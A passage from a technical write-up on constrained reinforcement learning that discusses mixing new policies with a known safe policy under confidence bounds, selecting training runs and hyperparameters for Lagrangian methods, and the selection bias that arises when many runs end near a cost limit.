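Training can also avoid infeasible rounds by mixing each new policy with a known safe one, as in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*. Suppose U₀ is an upper confidence bound on the safe policy's cost and U is one on the new policy's cost. If U is above the limit b, the new policy can run in at most a share

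(b − U₀) / (U − U₀)

of episodes. If U is within the limit, it can run in all of them.

If the limit is 0.5 and U₀ is 0.2, a new policy with no evidence about it has U = 1 and can run in 37.5% of episodes. This share rises as evidence lowers U. Suppose the new policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, the estimate is accurate, and the margin is Hoeffding's for a single policy. The share is then 71% after 100 episodes of that policy and 96% after 10,000.

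The bounds have to hold in every round at once, and one way to ensure this is to divide δ among the rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every mixture on the list is feasible, and the evaluator can choose among them by estimated reward alone.

These are mixtures, so an individual episode may still run an infeasible policy. Mixing the two policies' actions at every step would give a single policy, but its cost is not the average of their costs. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, a policy that switches between them at every step could hit the obstacle, even though both are safe. The conversion described earlier, based on how often the mixture visits each situation, avoids this only when the problem is small.

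### Choosing between seeds and settings

Even when a training method converges, so that there is no need to pick a round, someone still has to choose which training run to use. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a widely used software library, warns that Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to their settings, including the multiplier's initial value and learning rate.

In the May experiments, Lu and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one with the highest return among those whose average cost was at most the limit plus ε. They averaged costs over 10 episodes for each of five seeds. Adding ε raises the risk of choosing a policy that exceeds the limit, whereas a hard limit calls for subtracting a margin. They don't describe running new episodes for the chosen setting, so selection bias may affect the reported costs.

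*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), a paper on agents that adapt without retraining, uses a different rule to choose a fixed multiplier. It tests eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and considers only those below the value at which the average return first falls to 75% or less of the return with no penalty. From these, it keeps the values whose return is not clearly lower than with no penalty, judged by a band of two standard errors, and picks the one with the lowest violation rate.

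This rule selects on reward first and never compares the violation rate with an acceptable level. Oddly, noisier returns can lead to a safer choice, because they widen the band and may let in larger multipliers.

Convergence can make it harder to choose among runs, because all the final policies end up near the limit. Suppose 20 runs each produce a policy whose true cost is 0.01 over the limit, and the standard deviation of the cost per episode is 0.3. If we estimate each policy's cost from 50 separate episodes, at least one estimate will almost certainly fall within the limit, making that policy look feasible. With 2,000 episodes per policy, the probability is still 76%.

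Training with a lower limit, as in HC-RLHF, is therefore useful, but it works better with a converging method than with ordinary training. In the running example, ordinary training with a limit of 0.45 still saves only A and B, while a converging method would settle near a policy that takes A 45% of the time. That policy earns 0.45 of the possible 0.5 and has a 90% chance of passing a safety test at the real limit with about 850 new episodes, by the earlier formula.
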